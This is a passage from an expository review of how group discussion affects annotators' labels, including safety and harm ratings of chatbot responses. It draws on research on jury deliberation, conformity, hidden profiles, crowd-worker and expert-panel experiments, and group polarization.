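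Juries that may decide by majority tend to stop talking once they have enough votes, as *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment* (2019) notes in applying jury research to committees that judge students' progress. Any argument the remaining jurors had not yet made goes unheard. In *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, Grim, Singer and colleagues simulate juries of twelve. Each juror starts with 15 of the 100 reasons that bear on a case, and one juror at a time shares a reason with the rest. Juries that continued until everyone agreed reached the right verdict more often than juries that stopped at a simple majority or at 80%, presumably because more reasons came out. But the simulated jurors change sides only when a new reason tips the balance of the reasons they hold, so the model leaves out the main risk of a unanimity rule, which is that jurors give in because they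 are tired or embarrassed.

Game theorists have a different objection to unanimity: in theory, it can lead juries to convict innocent people more often than majority rule does. A juror's vote to convict changes the outcome only if everyone else also votes to convict, so a juror may treat the others' imagined agreement as evidence and vote "guilty" despite having doubts. In the experiments in *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, people learned from earlier votes they could see, but did not reliably make the subtler inference from imagined votes when everyone voted at once. Seeing a colleague's label is therefore likely to influence annotators more than any calculation about when their own label counts.

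### Being persuaded and giving in

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between informational influence, where people change their answers because they think others know something, and normative influence, where they give way to meet the group's expectations.

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known evidence that people give in to a group. A participant sat with a group of Asch's assistants and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. On selected rounds, the assistants all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. Some later said they had doubted their own eyes, which is a kind of informational influence, while others had known that the group was wrong. Conformity fell sharply when one assistant gave the right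 answer or when participants could write their answers privately.

Most participants' answers in Asch's experiment were still independent. Annotation also differs from Asch's task because harm in a response is seldom as obvious as the length of a line. This could make conformity worse, because an unsure annotator has more reason to give way, or more reasonable, because she also has more reason to think her colleagues might know better.

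Serge Moscovici reversed Asch's experiment by having a minority give the wrong answer. In a 1969 study, two assistants in a group of six described blue slides as green. The other four said "green" in about 8% of their answers when the assistants did so every time, and in close to 1% when the assistants were inconsistent. Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence by keeping to its position, because the others then have to ask why it is so sure. The effect was much smaller than the majority's effect in Asch's work, though the claim that a blue slide is green is also unusually hard to defend.

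Charlan Nemeth then studied how a minority affects the thinking of people it fails to persuade. In her 1980s experiments, people who faced a majority view tended either to adopt it or to keep their own, while people who heard a persistent minority considered more possibilities and found correct solutions that nobody had proposed. A social decision scheme does not account for this benefit. A lone annotator who says that a response is unsafe may fail to change the group's label but still lead her colleagues to notice a different problem with the response, or to read the next one more carefully.

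### Private dissent behind a verdict

Waters and Hans could look behind the verdicts because their questionnaire asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". Of the 3,497 jurors, 351, or 10%, would have decided against their jury's majority. Of these, 82 held out and hung the jury, and 269 went along. More than three quarters of the dissenters, then, gave the majority their votes without sharing its verdict. (The article's abstract puts private dissent at over one third of jurors, but its data show that this is roughly the share of juries with at least one dissenter: 38% by the strictest measure and up to 54% by another.)

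More than 40% of the dissenters who went along with the majority changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25% of other jurors. These dissenters had been less sure of their first votes than other jurors and had found it harder to decide. But they were more likely than majority jurors to say that one or two people had dominated the discussion, and they felt they had less time to express their views. Dissenters with allies were better able to hold out. Half of the hung juries had at least three dissenters, which agrees with Asch's finding that a single supporter makes it easier to resist the majority.

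Waters and Hans acknowledge a weakness in the "one-person jury" question. Some jurors may have given the opinion they held before deliberating, and others may have meant that they would have ignored a law they considered unfair. Jurors in the second group accepted that the law required their verdict but wished it didn't, so they weren't pushed into a false verdict. An annotator who applies a guideline she dislikes is in the same position.

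### The vote that tips a group

A dissenter may also give way because her vote is the only thing keeping the group from finishing. Until 2018, Louisiana required only ten of twelve jurors to agree on a verdict. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) found that of 1,960 criminal trials under this rule, fewer than 1% ended with nine votes to convict, while 17% ended with exactly ten. They infer that jurors who can tip the group into a verdict tend to do so. A simpler explanation is also possible, since a jury with nine votes has a reason to keep talking and a jury with ten can stop. Final votes would then cluster at ten even if jurors never considered whether their own vote was decisive.

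Their experiments are better evidence. Participants learned that someone had kept 80 cents of a dollar and given 20 cents to another person. Three other group members had already voted, two to one, to punish that person for the split. For some participants, a third vote to punish was enough to decide the outcome. For others, the group needed four votes, so it could no longer reach a decision. Among participants whose vote could decide the outcome, 60.0% voted to punish, compared with 40.5% of those whose vote could not. Everyone had seen the same two-to-one vote, so ordinary conformity can't explain the gap. When the others had voted two to one to acquit, being able to decide the outcome made almost no difference (74.2% against 73.4%).

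Some people in the four-vote condition may have seen no point in punishing because their vote couldn't change the outcome. A larger experiment with 1,633 participants makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. Participants who rated the selfish player before seeing the group's votes thought the player equally deserving of punishment, whether or not their own vote would turn out to be decisive. Among participants who gave their rating after seeing the votes, those who could decide the outcome thought the player deserved punishment slightly more, even though nobody had offered them a new fact or argument.

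This result makes it harder to tell persuasion from giving in. A project might ask annotators privately, after a discussion, whether they agree with the consensus label. Those who say yes may have heard a good reason, or they may have changed their opinion to match the vote that would let the group finish. To help separate the two, the project would need to compare their opinions before and after the discussion and look at the reasons they heard during it.

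Many labeling protocols let any annotator end a disagreement by giving way. In the SafeTutors project, for example, two annotators discuss an item, and it goes to a senior colleague only if they still disagree. Davenport and Winet found in an experiment that people held a juror more responsible for the outcome when the juror's vote blocked a conviction than when it completed one, especially under a unanimity rule. An annotator who keeps sending items to the senior colleague may likewise expect to be held more responsible than one who gives way.

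### The same jury, convened twice

A real jury hears a case once, so nobody can tell whether it would reach the same verdict again. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) solved this problem by having the same group discuss two similar cases online at different times. Members had new pseudonyms the second time, so they didn't realize that they had deliberated together before. Any difference between the two verdicts therefore couldn't come from members remembering who had said what the last time.

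Juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and her colleagues had expected early comments to send the same group in different directions on different occasions. The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, with discussion by text, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Groups that talked were consistent about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% for verdicts the researchers produced by pooling the votes of people who had not talked.

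A group's majority verdict can be less stable than its members' individual judgments, because one change of mind can reverse a close vote. Suppose three people each have a 63% chance of repeating their earlier judgment on a similar case. If they first split two to one, the same side has only about a 57% chance of winning again. Discussion prevents some of these reversals by turning a narrow majority into a larger one.

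Hu and colleagues attribute part of the juries' consistency to group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already leaned. If the initial majority makes the same mistake each time, discussion will make the juries repeat it more consistently. Rating scales raise further questions because people can also move toward the middle.

Discussion can break up the original camps. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue and then answer questions individually. The polls had 6,342 and 1,529 participants across 32 countries. The researchers ranked participants by their answers before and after the discussion and measured how well the rankings matched. If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, the order would stay the same. But on 97%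 of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, the order changed more among people who had deliberated than among people who only took the survey, so participants weren't just moving together toward one side.

These polls did not require a verdict, so a session could end without agreement and no one could hold up the group by disagreeing. That may explain part of the contrast with the jury experiments. But the topics, group sizes and measures also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring an answer. It does show that discussing a divided question doesn't always strengthen the initial majority.

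### From jurors to annotators

How far the jury figures apply depends on group size. Many annotation discussions involve two people, and a pair that disagrees has no majority. Confidence, persistence or seniority may then decide the label, and we can't tell which from the 90% figure. In a group of three, every dissenter is alone, which is the hardest position in Asch's experiments. With five annotators, a dissenter may have an ally. If 30% of the pool would say "unsafe", about 46% of the "unsafe" minorities in groups of five have two members rather than one. A bigger group therefore gives dissenters more support in discussion, even though it makes their view less likely to win a simple vote.

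Annotators also have less at stake than jurors, who may help send an innocent person to prison if they give way. An annotator who gives way changes one label among thousands, so she has less reason to hold out for an hour. Her colleagues also have less reason to press her, but if the form requires a single answer, the easiest course for everyone is to agree quickly. Jurors who favor acquittal are probably willing to block a verdict because a wrongful conviction is so serious, and we shouldn't expect the same resistance from someone defending a "mildly harmful" rating.

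Pay can strengthen this tendency. Annotators paid a fixed amount per item, rather than by the hour, lose money while they argue. Annotators may also work with the same people for weeks and depend on the project for their next contract. They can give way on one item in return for getting their way on another, and they may learn that frequent dissent lowers their agreement scores. Jury research offers little guidance on these effects because a jury normally disbands after one trial.

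Text chat is a smaller obstacle to applying these results, since the online juries whose majorities hardened also talked by text. In 2025, Nesta, a British innovation charity, compared online and in-person discussion in 36 workshops on AI in public services. It found no evidence that the format affected the quality of discussion or how much the 280 participants' attitudes changed. However, those sessions lasted three and a half hours and had trained facilitators, while annotators may have only a comment box and two minutes. Text chat does leave a transcript, so readers can see whether a dissenter changed her label after a new argument or after repeated requests to reconsider.

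## When does discussion make labels more accurate?

Discussion can correct a label when one annotator has noticed something the others missed and can point it out. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a word game. In one practice question, players looked for the word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The options were "business", "card" and "knot". Someone who picks "knot", because people tie knots, has forgotten that a knot is also a unit of speed. A partner can point this out in one sentence, after which "card" is hard to dispute.

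A vote can't make that correction, and adding voters makes the label less likely to be right on items where most people make the same mistake. If each annotator has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of 21 only about 17%. Discussion can do better on these items because one person with the right reason may persuade the rest, but only if she mentions what she noticed and her colleagues see that it matters.

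### Hidden profiles

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups discuss information that only some members have. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were considered. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, everyone read about that candidate's faults, but each member read about only a few of the strengths. The four members together still had every fact, but only about 18% of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because members can identify the best answer only by pooling what they know.

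Part of the problem is arithmetic. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that a fact comes up at all is

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ,

where n is the number of members who know it. In a group of three, this is 66% for a fact that everyone knows and 30% for a fact that one person knows. Groups also tend to return to facts they already share. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone knew everything. Groups did better when they mentioned more of their unshared information.

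Unlike these students, annotators all read the same item. One of them may still have information the others lack, because she noticed a detail in the text or knows something from elsewhere, such as the meaning of a slur in her dialect. Her colleagues can check the detail once she points it out, but they may have to take her word about the slur. A project can make annotators more likely to share such information by having each of them write down a reason before the discussion. This won't help if an annotator leaves out the crucial detail because she assumes everyone saw it.

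### Talking, or only learning that others disagree

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested discussion with 316 crowd workers on two tasks. In one, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, using 40 reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two. In the other, the relation task, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Official guidelines defined what counted, and 25 of the 40 sentences had a known correct label.

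The work had four sessions that began an hour apart. In the first, workers labeled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The software then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter. In the second session, each member explained their label in a text chat, under a pseudonym. In the third, everyone added at least one more comment and then privately gave a final answer, which could be either label or "irresolvable". They saw each other's final answers only in the last session, and the group never had to give a joint answer.

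On the relation sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussion than before. Schaekermann and colleagues also had 24 people reconsider their answers without new information, and 26 reconsider after seeing how others had labeled the text but without talking to them. Neither group improved detectably, so the gain seems to have come from the reasons workers gave each other. In a survey afterwards, one worker described pointing out "things in the sentence that were overlooked by others".

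Samples of 24 and 26 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from reconsidering alone. But workers who talked scored higher than both of these groups in direct comparisons, which is better evidence that discussion helps. The accuracy score left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which is a more serious problem. If discussion led doubtful workers to give up on the hardest sentences, the average would rise even if nobody had learned anything. Schaekermann and colleagues don't report how many answers they excluded for this reason.

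Accuracy on this task means applying the guidelines correctly. For example, the guidelines let a reader infer that a national official lives in her country but not that a city official lives in her city. The result therefore applies most directly to safety labels assigned under a detailed written policy, and less to preference labels, which often have no rule to follow.

### Which disputes end in agreement

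A case counted as resolved only if all the group's active members agreed on one of the two labels. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when more of their members called it subjective. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were almost 90% lower when all members called the case subjective than when none did. Groups also resolved fewer cases when members blamed the disagreement on a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence.

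These explanations are weak evidence that discussion settles only mistakes and leaves real differences of opinion alone, because workers chose them after the discussion, when they gave their final answers. Someone who has just failed to persuade two strangers has a good reason to decide that the question is a matter of taste. The type of task is a better test because the researchers fixed it beforehand, and groups were no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about the relation sentences. Discussion can evidently lead people to agree even on a question that may have no single right answer.

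Groups in which everyone wrote a similar amount resolved fewer cases. Among resolved cases with a known answer, they were also right less often, though this result was only just statistically significant. This is surprising, since hidden-profile research suggests that groups need to hear from everyone. A likely explanation is that the balance of words reflects how the argument is going. When one member has found the decisive detail, she explains it and the others briefly concede, but all three keep writing if no detail settles the case. If so, a project would gain nothing by encouraging one person to dominate.

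Two other patterns fit the idea that discussion improves labels by bringing out something people can check. Groups whose members said a case needed more expertise tended to settle on the wrong answer, presumably because no one in the group had that expertise. Groups that cited missing context tended to be right, and the guidelines told workers not to fill gaps in a sentence with guesses, so noticing the missing context helped workers reach the correct label.

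### The claim about groupthink

Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their design "effectively discourages groupthink", meaning that members did not blindly follow the majority. They examined 136 cases in which two workers had disagreed with a third, and found no significant difference between how often the group settled on the majority's label and how often it did not (p = 0.44). The published test statistic implies a split of 73 to 63, but not which outcome was more common. Either way, the first majority won about half the time, compared with about nine times in ten on real juries.

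The comparison with juries is misleading, however, because the cases the majority did not win include those that ended without agreement. Suppose the majority's label prevailed in 63 cases, the dissenter's in 5, and the other 68 ended without agreement. The test would give the same result, although the majority would have won 93% of the cases that the groups resolved. A project that needs one label for each case would probably settle many of the other 68 by a vote, which the majority would also win. Measuring groupthink would require reporting minority wins separately and, on the relation task, counting how often a dissenter who was right gave in.

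The choice of cases may also have affected the result. The researchers kept 206 three-person groups after exclusions, so the test omits 70 of them. The test may cover only the experiment's second phase, in which up to 16 groups discussed each of the ten most ambiguous texts per task. Groups would be especially likely to end without agreement on those texts, and each such case would count as evidence against groupthink.

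The bonus encouraged workers to agree. They were to earn an extra 50 cents for each case in which the whole group gave the expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". Few cases had an expert answer, so the researchers ended up paying every group that agreed on one of the two labels. With ten disputed cases, a worker could earn up to $5 in bonuses, compared with $6 for completing all four sessions. A dissenter who expected the other two to stand firm could earn the bonus only by joining them, and only if they turned out to be right.

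The experiment can't show whether the "irresolvable" option or the private final answers helped groups resist the majority despite this incentive, because no group held the same discussions without either feature. The two small comparison groups don't help, because their members never talked and the researchers used them only to study accuracy. Private answers are still a sensible precaution, given how much they reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

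### How much conversation it takes

Schaekermann and colleagues published the discussions from their study, and other researchers later used them to test a language model as a discussion partner. Two systems built for human workers, MicroTalk and Cicero, help show how much back-and-forth people need. In MicroTalk, which Ryan Drapeau and colleagues introduced in 2016, workers answer alone and some write a justification. A worker who gave the opposite answer reads that justification and may reconsider, but the two never talk. Cicero puts two workers who disagree into a live chat, then can match each of them with someone else. A worker persuaded of an unpopular answer may then argue for it with people she used to agree with.

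Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 difficult sentences from the same kind of relation task. The 38 workers who chatted improved their accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average, and the 12 who used MicroTalk's method improved by 6.8. Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that accuracy improves little when workers learn of a disagreement, somewhat more when they read one argument, and most when they can reply. However, the samples are small, and the two teams trained their workers differently.

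Conversation helps because a worker can respond to her partner's actual mistake, while someone writing a justification in advance has to guess what the mistake will be. In 42% of the relation chats that ended at the correct answer, one worker directly explained why the other's answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues also reorganized the guidelines into five short, named rules that workers could cite, and trained workers to recognize a good justification before they began any discussions. From the transcripts, the researchers judged that workers changed their answers because of an argument in 79% of cases and because they understood the rules better in 18%, though a transcript can't always show whether someone was persuaded or just tired of arguing.

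Twelve workers who played the word game with seven to ten options per question did even better, going from 66.7% to 98.8% correct. Expert testers had confirmed beforehand that every question had exactly one best answer, and players earned an extra 25 cents if they held that answer when a discussion ended. These conditions are about as favorable to discussion as possible. A choice between two reasonable chatbot responses seldom has an answer that everyone accepts once it is explained.

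### Doctors and sleep technologists

Medical researchers use discussion among experts to produce the reference labels for testing diagnostic AI. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) studied how doctors grade photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists first graded each photograph alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the panel finally graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of their first grades would have caught 88.1% of these cases, and the panel identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

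A second panel, of three ophthalmologists, graded the same photographs without discussion. Their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and a specialist then looked for the cause in each case. The most common cause, in 36% of cases, was overlooked microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. In 16%, the two panels disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. A colleague can point out an overlooked bulge or a speck of dust, so discussion is well suited to correcting many of these errors.

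Some of the specialists' own disagreements came instead from the grading rules. The standard scale was unclear about whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages was moderate or severe, and many disputes disappeared once the three agreed on more precise definitions. Some of them had also been using a different rule for diabetic macular edema, a related swelling of the retina, and found this out only when they met. In these cases, discussion improved consistency by supplying or correcting a rule, which a project could then write down for everyone else.

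These figures are partly circular, because Krause and colleagues measured each method against the panel's own consensus, which is 100% accurate by definition. They had no later diagnosis or independent panel to check the consensus against. One result offers some outside support. When they gave a computer model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but barely rose measured against the specialists' majority vote. The model had learned from other graders' labels, so its closer match to the consensus suggests that the specialists had found something real in the images. But the team had tuned the model's settings on 3,737 photographs labeled by the same discussion procedure, so the model may partly have picked up the panel's conventions.

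Experts can also agree too easily. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists assign one of five sleep stages to each of 1,920 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the stretches and met in person to discuss 30 of those. They had no time limit and could call a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

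The final decisions often differed from what a vote would have produced, with a kappa of 0.54 between the two. One technologist's original labels matched the decisions no better than chance (0.02), while the others' reached 0.63 and 0.50. These figures are low partly because the 30 cases were selected from those on which at least one technologist had disagreed. Schaekermann and colleagues take the gap between discussion and voting as some support for discussion, but it shows only that the two methods gave different labels, because there is no independent record of the true sleep stage. The technologist who scored 0.02 may have misread the disputed cases and been corrected by the discussion, or may have tended to give way.

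The recorded discussions revealed causes of disagreement that a vote would have missed. The technologists had magnified the signals on their screens by different amounts, so the same wave looked different to each of them. In three cases, a technologist's reading depended on how many times they had gone through the whole recording, because a patient's peculiarities become clearer toward the end. Three disagreements, one of which also depended on repeated viewing, disappeared as soon as the group had settled an earlier part of the same night.

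Other cases contained two sleep stages, and the group had to decide which one dominated. The researchers suspect that some of the ambiguity comes from forcing a gradual transition into a single category. If so, even a unanimous label for such a stretch doesn't show that the sleep was changing gradually.

### Hate speech in the Tigray war

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues report that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, "a gap that only deliberation among local experts can resolve". The figure comes from a 2025 study by Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and colleagues, *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, which examined posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. The sample was 340 posts, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*.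 Seven people with knowledge of the conflict, including journalists and activists, labeled the posts over four months under rules based on those of X (formerly Twitter), and met to discuss their disagreements.

The meetings did not eliminate disagreement among the experts, which fell from 71% to 40%, according to *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025). If 40% is the share of posts still in dispute after discussion, the experts settled fewer than half of their disagreements. The study's first author, writing as Nuredin Ali, says in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (2026) that experts initially disagreed in "as many as" 71% of cases and that this fell to 40% "through five rounds of deliberation". He may mean that in later rounds the experts disagreed less often even before discussion, because earlier meetings had taught them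 to read the posts in a similar way. The meetings would then have served partly as training, and the 40% would not measure how much disagreement remained after discussion.

Iyer also reports that 51% of the majority-vote labels differed from those the experts reached in the meetings. This figure probably covers only disputed posts, because if it covered every post, discussion would have overturned the vote on more than 70% of the disputed ones, even at the highest rate of disagreement. As with the sleep recordings, a large difference doesn't show which labels were better.

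The best evidence that discussion improved some labels is that the experts knew different things. The journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and the activists were better at recognizing slurs. Ali gives the example of "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Other speakers in Ethiopia and Eritrea may use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front, or for Tigrayans in general. Platform rules may protect a party less than an ethnic group, so an annotator who knows only one meaning can easily choose the wrong label. Relevant knowledge was split among the annotators, as in a hidden profile, and in some cases one annotator convinced all the others.

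The experts had more trouble agreeing on whether a post was dehumanizing. They understood the language and the war, so some of these disagreements may have been about what counts as dehumanizing. More discussion could produce a single label for such posts, but no one has shown that the label would be more accurate.

### Cost and dropout

A chat in Cicero took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering. Each of the two workers earned 50 cents per chat, so one chat cost as much as 20 independent labels at 5 cents each. More labels would not have corrected the errors on the hardest sentences, because voting without argument levels off at about 65% accuracy on similar questions. Chen and colleagues still advise against discussion for much ordinary training data, where more labels, though imperfect, may be better value. They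 would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

Krause and colleagues similarly used discussion to label the 3,737 photographs for tuning their model and the 1,958 for testing it, but not the more than 1.6 million used for training. A project could also try to predict which items people will dispute and collect extra labels only for those, but workers in the 2018 experiment predicted this poorly. They were 61% accurate for the relation sentences, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and no better than guessing for sarcasm.

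Discussion would be cheaper in the long run if it taught annotators to label later items correctly on their own. Chen and colleagues tested whether it taught workers anything by giving them new relation questions at the end of the experiment. Workers who had chatted scored 73.9%, compared with 66.7% for workers who had not argued at all, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Live discussion also depends on people turning up. In the 2018 experiment, 13.2% of workers left after labeling on their own, and only 78.2% completed all four sessions. Of 418 groups, 206 still had all three members for the discussion. Another 102 continued with two members, one on each side of the disagreement, and these pairs were more likely to reach agreement than full groups. Cicero lost only three workers after training because it kept them in an online waiting room until a partner was free. Before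 that, however, it turned away more than a third of its recruits for failing the training quiz.

Schaekermann and colleagues had to exclude the remaining 110 groups, including any in which the dissenter had dropped out and left two people who agreed. In a working project, those two would probably have decided the label. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the dissenter comes back to argue. In a project that loses many annotators between sessions, discussion will probably turn fewer correct minority judgments into final labels.

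## Does discussion moderate ratings of harm or push them to extremes?

Many safety labels are points on a scale. The raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), for example, scored online comments from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic). Annotators who picked different points would seem likely to settle somewhere in the middle when they talk.

Psychologists expected discussion to moderate a committee's decisions until 1961, when James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found that groups took bigger risks than their members had chosen alone. Later experiments found that groups whose members began cautious became more cautious still. Both are cases of group polarization, in which a group's members move further in the direction they already leaned, rather than splitting into two camps as the name might suggest. In one experiment, for example, moderately feminist women became more strongly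 feminist after talking to each other.

### A punishment scale and a blank for dollars

*Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, tested how discussion changes people's judgments on two kinds of scale. The researchers formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members, from 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona. Each jury watched a video about one of 15 cases in which an injured person blamed a company. The company already owed $200,000 in compensation, and the jury had to decide how much more to make it pay as punishment, known as punitive damages.

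Jurors first answered alone, then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. They did this twice for the same case, once on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe) and once by writing a dollar amount in a blank. Some juries started with the scale and others with dollars. These are the results for five of the cases:

| Injury | Mean rating, jurors alone | Mean rating, juries | Median award, jurors alone | Median award, juries |
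| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaman hurt by molten sulphur | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Disabled man hurt by a wheelchair lift | 4.54 | 5.42 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Driver hit by a train | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Secretary made ill by a computer monitor | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Child burned when pajamas caught fire | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

Discussion raised punishment ratings for the ten most serious cases and lowered them for the other five. This is group polarization, but the average shift was only about a third of a point in either direction. Dollar awards in the serious cases rose much more because they had no upper limit. Awards in the weakest cases were already at or near zero and had little room to fall.

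The dollar awards also became less predictable. The standard deviation of the juries' awards was about $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of their members' individual awards. Schkade and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the higher average, because larger dollar awards vary more. Even among juries that agreed on a rating of 4, the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

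Bounded ratings were far more consistent from one jury to another, but discussion may not deserve the credit. Differences between cases accounted for 34% of the variance in individual punishment ratings and 53% of the variance in jury ratings. Simply averaging six private ratings would keep the differences between cases and cut the remaining variance to a sixth, which gives

0.34 / (0.34 + 0.66/6) ≈ 0.76.

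By this estimate, an average would have separated mild cases from serious ones better than the juries did. The loss looks smaller by another figure in the paper, a correlation of 0.69 between sets of jury ratings. The online juries that Hu and colleagues convened twice were more consistent than pooled votes, but the same people met both times. A project that relabels its data will often use different annotators, so the Phoenix comparison is closer to its situation.

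The experiment's analysis covers only the 401 juries that agreed on both scales. The other 108 may well have started further apart, so the results describe groups that found agreement fairly easy. Jurors also never gave a second private rating on the scale they had just discussed, so it is unclear whether they believed the more extreme verdict or just accepted it.

### Is it 21% or 27%?

According to the working paper, 21% of verdicts were at least as high as the highest judgment any juror had made alone (20% in a footnote). Feigenson (2003) gives the figure as 27% in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book that includes the study.

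Both figures can be right, because Feigenson's 27% covers only juries that awarded some money. In the working paper, 63 of the 401 juries gave a punishment rating of zero, and nearly all of those awarded nothing. That leaves about 340 juries, and 27% of 340 is about 92, or 23% of all 401. The 23% would be slightly lower if juries that gave a low rating above zero but awarded no money were also excluded from the 340. The working paper doesn't state which juries its figure covers, but if it covers all of them, that explains most of the gap. The 27% figure is the better one to cite, as long as the citation says it covers only juries that awarded money.

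However, this figure is for dollar amounts. It doesn't show how often juries went above their harshest member's rating on the 0–8 scale, which is the relevant measure for a project that uses severity ratings.

### Exxon's support

Exxon helped pay for the research while it was contesting a very large punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge the support and write that Exxon is not responsible for their analysis or conclusions. The dispute reached the US Supreme Court in 2008. In a footnote quoted by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the Court named the study among several that Exxon had partly funded and wrote, "we decline to rely on it."

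Exxon had an obvious interest in evidence that juries award money erratically, and the researchers later argued that juries should no longer set punitive awards. Exxon had less to gain from the finding that juries lower their ratings of mild cases and raise those of serious ones, which also fits decades of earlier work on polarization. Shari Diamond and Jonathan Casper also found a rise in awards, reporting in 1992 that mock juries awarded 26% more than their average member. Feigenson declined to prejudge the research by its funding, though he complains that it reports no significance tests for the shift in awards.

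### Why a group can go further than any of its members

Suppose five annotators rate a chatbot's response for harm from 0 to 8, and their scores are 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6. The average is 5.6, and no weighted average could exceed 6. When they discuss the response, one annotator points out that it names a dangerous drug combination, another that it gives doses, and a third that the user mentioned being 15. Each detail alone had seemed to justify a 5 or a 6, but after hearing all three, the group agrees on 7. Discussion can also push low ratings lower. Scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 can become a consensus label of 0 if each annotator had a different reason for finding the response nearly harmless.

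Discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans because its members know more arguments for that side, so most of the new arguments they hear support it. Psychologists call this the persuasive-arguments explanation. The group may be right to move. If three annotators start with no view, and each finds separate evidence that makes them 70% sure a response breaks the rules, together they should be about 93% sure, because their odds multiply to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. But if all three noticed the same phrase, they have only one piece of evidence and should still be 70% sure. They may well feel more certain after hearing two colleagues repeat their own reason.

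Feigenson interprets the jury results more charitably. Jurors who favored punishment may have heard good arguments that hadn't occurred to them, and he thinks that is what deliberation is for. But even good, independent arguments can mislead a group if they all come from people who already agree, because nobody argues the other side.

A second explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold an admirable position slightly more firmly than others do. An annotator who considers herself careful about harm may rate a response 6, learn that everyone else did too, and raise her rating to 7. Experiments have found that people shift after merely learning where others stand, without hearing any arguments. *Crowdsourcing punishment* found that a group's preferences also influenced how people punished, but conformity alone can't move a group past its most extreme member, because each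 annotator only moves toward the group's average.

The third explanation applies mainly to money. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), the published version of the jury study, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade attribute the rise in dollar awards, which they call a "severity shift", to a rhetorical advantage for the harsher side: a juror who wants to punish a rich company can always say that the proposed sum would barely affect it, and the jury can write any larger number in the blank. This is plausible, but Feigenson points out that it is hard to assess without analyzing what the jurors said to each other.

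Averaging also accounts for some of the rise. If six jurors favor awards of $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $5 million, their median is $250,000 and their mean is $1 million. A jury that settled on the mean would award four times the median even if no juror had become harsher. Averaging can't explain the verdicts that matched or exceeded the highest figure any juror had favored.

Harshness doesn't have a general advantage in discussion, since juries lowered their ratings of the mild cases. MacCoun and Kerr found that in criminal trials, jurors who favor acquittal tend to have the advantage. In *What do other people think he deserves?*, Gill and Zungu (2023) planted an assistant in small groups of students discussing a man who had committed a double murder. Learning about the man's terrible upbringing reduced the students' outrage, especially when the assistant argued for giving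 it great weight. When the assistant argued for ignoring it, the students' outrage and compassion didn't change. The students gave these opinions privately afterwards, so they were not just being polite.

### What this means for harm scales

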